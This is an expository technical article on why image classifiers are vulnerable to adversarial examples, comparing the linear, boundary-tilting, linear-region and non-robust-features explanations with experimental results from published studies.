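They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To move an image from the black class to the boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey. Moving it the same distance past the boundary turns the right half white, so the image then really does belong to the other class.

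Whether the argument about dimension holds depends on how well the weights align with the images. Enlarging an image of a digit mostly repeats information already there, so the terms wᵢxᵢ keep adding up and the score grows in proportion to n. If the weights and pixels were unrelated, those terms would largely cancel and the score would grow only as √n, while the worst-case shift would still grow as n. The theorems on random networks describe this second case, and a trained classifier lies somewhere between the two.

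Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out the intermediate cases exactly for linear classifiers. Let w* be the weights that determine the correct answer, w the weights the model has learned, and w⊥ the part of w perpendicular to w*. They counted only perturbations that leave the true score w*·x unchanged. Under the Euclidean norm, such a perturbation can change the model's answer if and only if

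ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

In the black-and-white problem, the learned weights match the true ones almost perfectly, so w⊥ is close to zero and no small perturbation of this kind succeeds. When there is a fixed mismatch between the weights and the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the probability that an attack exists tends to 1 as the dimension grows. For example, if the cosine of the angle between w and w* is 0.9 and the budget is 5% of a typical input's length, the formula gives a probability of about 46% in 784 dimensions and almost 100% in 150,528.

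Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images hardly vary in many directions of the input space. A classifier can put large weights on those directions with little effect on its accuracy, because the data barely move along them. These weights tilt its boundary until it lies close to the data, and a small step in one of those directions then crosses it.

In one of their examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the answer for only 0.2% of inputs. In a follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that the average distance from the data to the boundary is

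½D cos θ,

where D is the distance between the averages of the two classes and θ is the tilt away from the boundary that separates those averages. If the tilt in the example is measured in this way, the distance shrinks about sixfold, from 0.99 to 0.16 of its maximum.

Their experiments on 3s and 7s showed that such tilting happens in practice. They varied the strength of regularisation, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The SVM's tilt was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. The heavily tilted classifiers fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained without regularisation, the tilt reached 87 degrees. Although this classifier was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked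 like static, as they do for GoogLeNet.

The objection corrects the linear explanation but leaves its strict case standing, because a tilted linear classifier still applies one formula to every input, and that formula gives the wrong answer. Linearity lets small changes add up, but they cause errors only if the model has put weight on directions that have little to do with the correct answer.

Tilting through overfitting is no better established than the original hypothesis as an explanation for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin presented it as a conjecture. In 2018 they found that stronger regularisation made LeNet, a small convolutional network, harder to fool on MNIST and cut its test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, but in their experience the benefit faded as models became more non-linear. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two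 networks trained on different images should overfit in different ways. The leftover random weights in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues do not easily explain transfer either, since they differ between networks.

### Straight slopes and steep slopes

Experiments with adversarial training suggest that more robust networks behave more linearly near each image, although the phrase "too linear" implies the opposite. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes a training method that rewards a network for behaving linearly around each image. The resulting networks had the best robustness then reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares ImageNet classifiers by how far the loss departs from a straight line between randomly perturbed copies of an image. The departure was about a hundred times smaller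 in robustly trained classifiers than in an ordinary one. Part of that difference may only reflect a flatter loss, because the measure is not scaled by gradient size.

The derivation for a linear score shows why linearity and robustness are compatible. The worst shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a linear function with small weights shifts little. A classifier is vulnerable when its slope is steep compared with the margin, the distance between the score and the value at which the answer changes. A straight slope makes the attacker's search easy because the gradient at the starting image remains useful throughout the search.

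Many-step attacks show where the linear approximation fails. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step and PGD could not improve on it. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained to resist FGSM are still vulnerable to many-step attacks, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. The loss of those networks must curve enough within the budget that a single step misses perturbations that many steps can find.

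Recent work tends to treat linearity as one part of a larger explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argues that how a network packs many internal features into few dimensions determines which directions are sensitive.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain adversarial examples without relying on linearity. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to a given class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point, so any photograph has a confidently misclassified neighbour.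 Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

A linear classifier also fits this description, because the inputs it confidently assigns to a class fill all the space on one side of a flat boundary, in every dimension. The classifier for black and white half-images fits it too, but small perturbations cannot fool that classifier. So neither high dimension nor linearity produces adversarial examples by itself. In both accounts, the distance from the boundary to the real images also matters.

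## Whether a clean image and its adversarial version share a linear region

Logistic regression applies one formula to every input, but a ReLU network has a formula for each linear region. On the strictest reading of the linear explanation, a clean image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, so one formula gives both the right answer and the wrong one. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur tested this reading in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They found many regions between the two images and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Their measurements refute the strict reading, but a one-step attack can succeed even when the two images lie in different regions.

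### Finding where the formula changes

Their method, ExactLine, finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Suppose a first-layer unit has a total of q at one end of the line and r at the other. A fraction t of the way along, its total is q + t(r − q), which reaches zero at

t = q/(q − r).

If this t lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches there. ExactLine calculates t for every first-layer unit and cuts the line at those points. No first-layer unit switches within a piece, so the layer turns each piece into another straight line. The same calculation then gives the cuts for the next layer. By the last layer, the network computes one linear formula on each piece.

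In the two-unit network described earlier, moving the input in a straight line from (−0.3, 0.4) to (−0.5, 0.6) lowers the total of h₂ from 0.3 to −0.1, while h₁ stays at 0.1. If t is the fraction of the line covered, h₂ switches off at t = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The output rises from −0.2 to 0.1 up to that point and then stays level. It passes zero at t = 0.5, when both units are still on, so the network's answer becomes wrong inside the clean input's linear region, even though the altered input lies in a different one.

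A large network could in principle cut the line into an enormous number of pieces, but in practice most units stay either on or off along the whole line. ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

### Adversarial and random directions compared

Sotoudeh and Thakur examined MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained normally, adversarially with PGD, or with DiffAI, which lowers an upper bound on the loss over all perturbations up to a set size. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and another to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance. They divided the number of linear pieces on each line by its length to get a density.

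For one photograph of a bird, the line from the original to the adversarial version, which the network labelled "cat", had a density of 212.60. The line from the original to a randomly perturbed version, which the network still labelled "bird", had a density of 129.46. The table gives the ratio of the adversarial density to the random density across the images tested.

| Images and training | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
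|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 1.47 | 1.67 | 2.03 |

The adversarial direction consistently crossed more regions on CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller on MNIST, and it disappeared for about a quarter of the digits in the ordinary network.

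Crossing many regions would matter little if the network's formula were almost the same in each. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The difference averaged more than 250% over all the images they tested.

### What a one-step attack needs

Sharing a region is a strict condition in a large network, because no unit can switch. If a perturbation switched each of 1,000 units independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that none of them switched would be about 0.004%. The random perturbations also crossed many regions, but the network still classified the image as a bird, so crossing regions does not by itself cause an error.

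Goodfellow and colleagues also probably didn't mean to claim that the two images share a region. They called networks "too linear" to resist linear perturbations, and they described a maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction as "conspicuously piecewise linear". A piecewise linear score can change slope where the line crosses into another region. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient.

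The gradient measurement is therefore the more serious objection. If the 250% is the length of the difference between the two gradients relative to the length of the starting one, a change of direction alone cannot explain it, because even a complete reversal gives only 200%. The gradient must typically have grown as well. On average, a single linear approximation describes these networks poorly between an image and its adversarial version, but a few images with very small starting gradients could raise the average change considerably.

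A one-step attack can work even when the gradient changes this much. The total change in a score f along the line is

f(x + δ) − f(x) = t₁(g₁·δ) + t₂(g₂·δ) + …,

where tₖ is the fraction of the line that lies in piece k and gₖ is the gradient there. Only the slope along δ counts. Suppose the gradient at the clean input is (1, 1), so that the attacker raises the score fastest by increasing both coordinates equally. In a later region the gradient is (3.5, −1.5), a difference of exactly 250%. The score still rises at the same rate, because 3.5 − 1.5 = 1 + 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which leaves plenty of room for the gradient to change without affecting the slope along one particular line.

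So the attacker needs to take a large enough step in a direction that stays useful on average. The ExactLine results are compatible with such a direction existing, and the success of FGSM suggests that one often does. But this is a much weaker property than linearity.

Sotoudeh and Thakur took the extra regions in the adversarial direction as a sign that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions. A more ordinary explanation is that a direction that changes the score quickly also tends to change the units' totals quickly, so more of those totals pass zero over the same distance. The excess is also small compared with the difference in damage. By the earlier calculation for a linear score, an aligned perturbation changes the score 28 times as much as a random one on MNIST and 55 times as much on CIFAR-10, whereas the median region densities differ by factors of 1.36 and 1.78.

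### How many units an attack switches

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, separated the effect of switching units from the linear effect of a perturbation. If the network computes w·x + c in the clean image's region and w′·x + c′ in the altered image's region, the output changes by

w′·δ + [(w′ − w)·x + (c′ − c)].

The term w′·δ is the change in the output of a linear classifier with weights w′, and the part in square brackets is zero if no unit switches. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the weights and for a small enough step, the fraction of units that switch tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. They then ran an attack of 1,000 small steps on a four-layer MNIST network. The percentage of units switching at each step stayed fairly small throughout, though small percentages can still add up over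 a long attack.

The share of the damage that this split attributes to switching depends on which region's weights are used in the linear term. In the two-unit example, w′·δ is zero, so the whole rise of 0.3 appears in the brackets. If the linear term uses the clean region's weights instead, it is 0.4 and the correction is −0.1. The answer changed before any unit switched, so a large term in brackets does not show that switching caused the error.

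Accuracy figures from the same MNIST network better show how much an attacker can do with a single gradient. With ε = 0.2, FGSM cut accuracy from 99.31% to 42.01%. A one-step attack by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, which follows the difference between two class scores instead of the loss, cut it to 28.43%, so some of FGSM's failures came from following the loss rather than from any change in the gradient along the way. Repeating their attack in small steps with fresh gradients cut accuracy to 7.36%. The starting gradient was therefore enough to fool the network on roughly 70% of the digits, and updating it fooled the network on most of the rest.

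They suggested that an attacker might sometimes gain by using the whole budget at once to switch many units. Their example was PGD from random starting points, which reduced accuracy to 5.12%. But they gave PGD 100 attempts per image, and that alone could explain its small advantage.

Many ReLU units can switch on or off without changing the gradient much. Bubeck and colleagues studied random networks. By a rough calculation, in such a network with 784 inputs and one layer of 10,000 ReLU units, a gradient step of length 1 switches about 1% of the units, or about 100, but changes the gradient by only about 15%. In experiments on random networks with one to six hidden layers, Bubeck and colleagues found that the step needed to reverse the output stayed about the same length as they varied the number of inputs and units.

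*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites 2022 work by Gamba and colleagues, who found that many nearby regions in trained networks have similar formulas and argued that counting regions can exaggerate how non-linear a network is. This is compatible with the 250% figure, since small differences between neighbours can add up over a long line.

A clean image and its adversarial version sometimes share a linear region. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) presents an attack that searches one linear region at a time. Within a region, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. The attack starts with the clean image's region, which in some cases already contained the best adversarial example. More often the attack had to look elsewhere, so it also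 samples other regions around the image. On two small MNIST networks, it found the smallest possible perturbation for all 50 images checked.

### Fewer regions in robust networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that robust training can greatly reduce the number of regions. Along adversarial lines on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a median of 3.37 times as many regions as the DiffAI network and 1.48 times as many as the PGD network. The ratios were almost the same along random lines. On a quarter of the adversarial lines, the ordinary network had at least about five times as many regions as the DiffAI network. On MNIST, however, the adversarially trained PGD network typically had slightly more regions than the ordinary one.

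As with a linear score, local linearity helps against an attack only if the gradient is also small. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) points out that a stable gradient can be large or small. Suppose two networks are exactly linear within a perturbation budget of 8/255, and both give an image a score 2 above the value at which the answer changes. If the absolute gradient entries add up to 100 in one network, an attacker can lower the score by 3.1 and change the answer. If they add up to 20 in the other, an attacker can lower the score by only 0.6, which is too little to change the answer.

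A network with hidden layers can be nearly flat around each training image and still give different outputs for different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a linear model cannot do this, because its slope is the same everywhere. For a ReLU network to do this, its changes in slope would have to occur away from the training images.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, observed this arrangement forming during ordinary training. They counted the units that switch within a small neighbourhood of each image. The count fell, rose, and fell again late in training. In maps of a small MNIST network, the regions gathered around the decision boundary during the final fall. A CIFAR-10 network became resistant to PGD in the same period, and after 200,000 training steps its accuracy under attack was almost as high as on clean images.

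There are reasons to be cautious about that robustness result. The attack took only ten steps, and after such long training a network may be so confident that the gradient of its loss almost vanishes, which would leave PGD little to follow. The effect also did not appear in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, looked for a theoretical link between region density and robustness. They added small random amounts to the units' constants and defined local complexity as the average density of region boundaries near the data. A unit contributes more to this density if its total changes quickly with the input and is close to zero. They proved that local complexity bounds from above the network's total variation, which measures how much its output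 changes across the data. The bound must also depend on other properties of the network, because a single linear piece can be steep. The bound also limits only the average slope, but an attacker looks for the worst case.

None of this establishes that having fewer regions makes a network robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether one causes the other or a third factor causes both. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where their paper was published, raised the same limitation.

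Training methods that directly reward linearity provide better evidence about cause. One of them, ELLE, by Rocamora and colleagues (2024), addresses a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to many-step attacks. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points a and b within the budget around an image, and a point c between them, a fraction α of the way from a to b. It then adds the penalty

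|L(c) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b)|²,

which is zero if the loss L is linear between a and b. This penalty reduces the failure even with large budgets and long training. Linearity of the loss thus does contribute to robustness here, probably because it keeps the one-step attacks used in training close to the worst case. But ELLE does not count regions, and a network could satisfy the penalty with many regions whose formulas are nearly the same.

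Some robust networks' internal activations also follow a straighter path over a sequence of images. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply this path bends. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, adversarial training strongly reduced this curvature, to below that of the image sequence itself. Making the same classifier insensitive to small shifts of the picture reduced the curvature only slightly. At least one other adversarially trained network showed no significant reduction relative to the images. Because the measure compares different images, it does not show how linear a network is within a perturbation budget.

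### Networks without exact linear regions

Exact linear regions require piecewise linear components such as ReLU units. Many current models instead use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The gradients of these models generally change at least slightly whenever the input does. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, so they generally have no exact linear regions even if their other layers use ReLU.

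For models with smooth activations, researchers can still ask how much the gradient changes and whether its direction stays useful. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, may make a linear approximation more accurate because their slope changes gradually. Montanari and Wu's theorem also covers smooth activations, so a one-step attack does not need linear regions.

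Humayun and colleagues approximated region boundaries in transformers by using sign changes in the units' totals. In a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare, the number of sign changes near the data fell while the model became more resistant to PGD perturbations of its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text). However, a GELU unit bends gradually around a sign change instead of suddenly switching formulas.

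Smooth activations also let researchers vary how sharply each unit bends. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures this by the largest second derivative of the activation function. This value is zero for a straight line and not finite for a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. In adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the value was between about 4 and 10, so the units closest to linear did not give the most robust classifier. Sharper bends increased the curvature of the loss, while gentler ones limited the functions the network could represent.

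## The non-robust features explanation

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up to a large change in a score. It doesn't explain why a trained network puts weight on directions that people can't see, or why networks trained on different images favour the same directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that those directions help predict the label. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with their categories, both in the training set and in new images. A network that learns these patterns becomes more accurate, but an attacker can then fool it by altering them.

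### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions assume two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from an input to a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that they are comparable. Below, E stands for the average over the data.

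- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget: E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. The minimum is over all allowed δ, and the attacker can choose a different δ for each input.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition but its correlation under attack is negative.

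Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the norm and the budget.

In a made-up example, an input has 3,073 coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 90% of the time. Each of the others equals 0.05y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 52% of the time. But most of the noise cancels when these 3,072 coordinates are added, so their sum predicts the label very accurately. The table shows the effect of letting an attacker change every coordinate by up to 0.1.

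| Feature | Correlation with label | Accuracy | Correlation under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.80 | 90% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Sum of the other 3,072, rescaled | 0.94 | 99.7% | −0.94 | 0.3% |

The sum is the better feature on ordinary data, but it is nearly always wrong under attack. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but here the weights have a large total because the coordinates do predict the label.

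*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the definitions to many classes. A feature for one class is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead. The paper also compares two classifiers of organ images. The pixels that mattered most to the robust one followed the anatomy more closely.

### Why ordinary training does not tell them apart

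In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and answers with the sign of the total, b + Σ w_f·f(x). The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

−E[y(b + Σ w_f·f(x))] = −b·E[y] − Σ w_f·E[y·f(x)].

Each feature enters this formula only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)], so the loss does not depend on whether the feature would survive an attack. The losses researchers use in practice are more complicated, but they too depend only on how well the outputs fit the labels of unperturbed data. Ordinary training would therefore favour the sum in the example above. Adversarial training uses the worst loss within the budget, so relying on the sum would raise the loss.

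*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a result of this kind for an idealised dataset in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense. Gradient descent on the ordinary loss mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. The proof shows how a preference for non-robust features can arise, but real photographs may not share the dataset's structure.

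### A training set without the fragile features

If adversarial examples come from fragile patterns in the data, removing those patterns should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep. They treated the activations of its second-to-last layer, which feed a final linear classifier, as the features the network uses.

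For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps. The aim was to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂,

where x′ is the picture being changed and g gives the activations in that layer. They then gave x′ the label of x. The robust network responds to the two pictures in nearly the same way. Any other pattern in x′ should come from the random starting image, which has no connection with the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network.

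They then trained new networks on both sets by the ordinary method, without adversarial training. The attacks below limit the Euclidean norm of the change to the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of norm 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each coordinate by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
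|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robustified images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, though less so than adversarial training did. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not change that result much. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the network had the same components and training method as its vulnerable counterparts. So neither the components nor the training method is enough by itself to make a network vulnerable on every dataset.

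Later tests found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 4/255 against a network trained on robustified images, and its accuracy fell to about 12%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original procedure and measured 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6% at the same budgets.

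Crawford and colleagues argue that the network trained on robustified images had gone back to using non-robust features. When they repeated the reconstruction procedure to match this network's activations, the resulting pictures resembled the random starting image more than the target, as they did with an ordinary network. In their view, a training set cannot force a network to use robust features, because a large, robust pattern contains smaller, fragile patterns that also predict the label.

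### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the class they imitate. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the rule turns every cat into a deer and every dog into a frog.
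3. They used 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the classifier choose the target class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A network that learned only what people can see should do no better than chance if the targets were random, and worse if they were fixed, because it would then learn, for example, to label cats as deer.

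| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original categories, so if the test set has the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so its figures are easier to compare with chance (10%). Crawford and colleagues obtained similar CIFAR-10 results of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

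The fixed-target result is more striking because the visible content of every image pointed to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also tested that network on a test set whose labels they had changed by the same rule. The network gave the changed label, such as "deer" for a cat, 16.2% of the time and the true label 43.7% of the time, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones.

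They then repeated the experiment with perturbations designed to fool an adversarially trained network, which should not use the faint patterns. The new network gave the moved label 65.5% of the time and the true label 5.8%. A new network therefore learned about the true classes from perturbations of this kind only when they were designed to fool a network that used non-robust features.

### Why perturbations transfer

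If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that alters those patterns should fool both. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks with no training images in common. It would also explain why the second network often makes the same mistake as the first, which the linear explanation doesn't fully account for. The perturbation adds patterns typical of a particular class, and any network that uses those patterns will tend to choose that class.

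To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-target CIFAR-10 set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. VGG, an older design, was lowest on both measures. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if the network being tested chose the attacker's target class.

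Five architectures are a small sample, and both measurements may just reflect how similar each architecture is to ResNet-50. Still, when a new network was trained on adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, it learned nothing useful about the true classes, which supports the link.

Whether networks share features also depends on how they learn. Li and colleagues compared supervised networks, which learn from labelled images, with networks that learn from unlabelled images through tasks such as filling in missing patches. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

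Li and colleagues also trained networks by four methods on the robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy as a fraction of what each method achieved with the original images. The lowest fraction was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method rather than "real" features. This standard is stricter than the original definition, which requires only a correlation with the label. But their results count against the idea that any two accurate models will rely on the same fragile patterns.

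### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the theory exactly for two classes of inputs with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The classes have opposite averages and the same spread, which can be wider in some directions than in others. If the directions vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. A direction along which the two classes differ only slightly can therefore get a large weight if the inputs within each class vary very little along it.

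Suppose the class averages are ±1 in a wide direction with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.1 in a narrow direction with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier's weights are then 1 and 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 9%. With equal weights, accuracy would be 86% on ordinary inputs and 79% under a perturbation of the same size.

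The main result is that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Under the attacker's budget, a step of 0.2 is equally small in every direction. The classifier in effect measures a step against the usual variation in that direction, and 0.2 is four standard deviations in the narrow direction. For a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction. With adversarial training, the classifier learns the correct averages but overestimates the variation in the narrow directions, which reduces their weights.

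Tanay and Griffin also attributed adversarial examples to large weights on low-variance directions, but they thought overfitting produced those weights. The relabelling experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. If the perturbations exploited only chance patterns in one training set, a new network that learned from them would do poorly on new photographs. The new network's high test accuracy shows that the perturbations exploit at least some real patterns in the data.

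### The same features give right and wrong answers

According to this account, a network can get an adversarial example wrong through the same process it uses to classify ordinary images correctly. Suppose a network has learned to detect a faint pattern that is common in photographs of deer, which helps it recognise real deer. If an attacker adds the pattern to a photograph of a cat, the network correctly detects the pattern and raises the score for "deer" as usual, although the animal is still a cat.

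Here, "the same mechanism" means the same learned features, and the comparison is between the altered cat and ordinary deer, not between the altered cat and the clean one. The explanation makes no prediction about linear regions, activation patterns or effective paths. It could be correct even if the clean and altered cat lie in different linear regions and use largely different paths.

The evidence for this mechanism is also indirect. The experiments compare the accuracy of networks trained on different images but do not trace which units respond to an adversarial example. The formal definition treats a feature as a function of the input, which need not match any single unit or direction in the network's activations.

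If the same detectors produce correct answers and adversarial errors, removing them should usually reduce accuracy. In the robustified-image experiment, the adversarially trained network was about four percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. This loss isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset on which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which such features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better.

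The account also implies a limit on how well people can understand these networks. If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation based only on recognisable patterns will leave out part of what determines the output.

Engstrom and colleagues clarified that some adversarial examples may come from overfitting or other flaws in a model rather than from useful features. They claim that fixing such flaws would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because a network could still learn fragile patterns that predict the label.

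### Leakage of robust features

Gabriel Goh questioned how much of the accuracy in the random-target experiment came from non-robust features. A perturbation can also change a robust feature slightly, and a new network may be able to learn from that change. Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature's original value is unrelated to the new label. But the attacker moves it up for images relabelled "cat" and down for images relabelled "dog", which creates a weak correlation that the new network could use.

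In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. Using only those features, a linear model trained on the random-target images scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Since chance is 10% and the full network scored 63.3%, leakage could explain a substantial part of the result. It might explain more, because Goh tested only linear features. The control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests leakage. They perturbed images to fool the robust network into predicting random targets, and a new network trained on those images scored 25.2%.

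Engstrom and colleagues replied that this possibility was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets. In that version, a robust feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse the correlation. When cat images are relabelled "dog", for example, the feature moves only from +1 to 0.9. Goh's test supports the reply, since the same ten features gave only 6.81% accuracy with fixed targets, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

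In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also found a weakness in the formal definition. A useful, robust feature mixed with a useless, fragile one can count as a useful, non-robust feature. The mixture correlates with the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse that correlation through its fragile part, even though the fragile part predicts nothing.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. If mixtures were the explanation, they reasoned, the perturbation would alter only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on those images would do badly on the original test set. Finding a definition that excludes these mixtures remains an open problem.

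### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes. Wallace then labelled the training images with its answers and kept only the 18,768 images whose labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly.

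In an even stranger version, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits and then used it to label pictures of clothing. The labels made no sense; one dress was labeled "8". A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Even the first network's wrong answers carry information about how it makes decisions. On this reading, the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is also distillation, and the new network does well because it recovers part of a network that was already accurate.

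Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is compatible with their account. The new network could not have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment also worked with different architectures. It must have learned similar features, and it would do well on new photographs only if those features were useful. They explained Wallace's result in the same way. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that mistake can learn the same association, and will then often label real frogs correctly.

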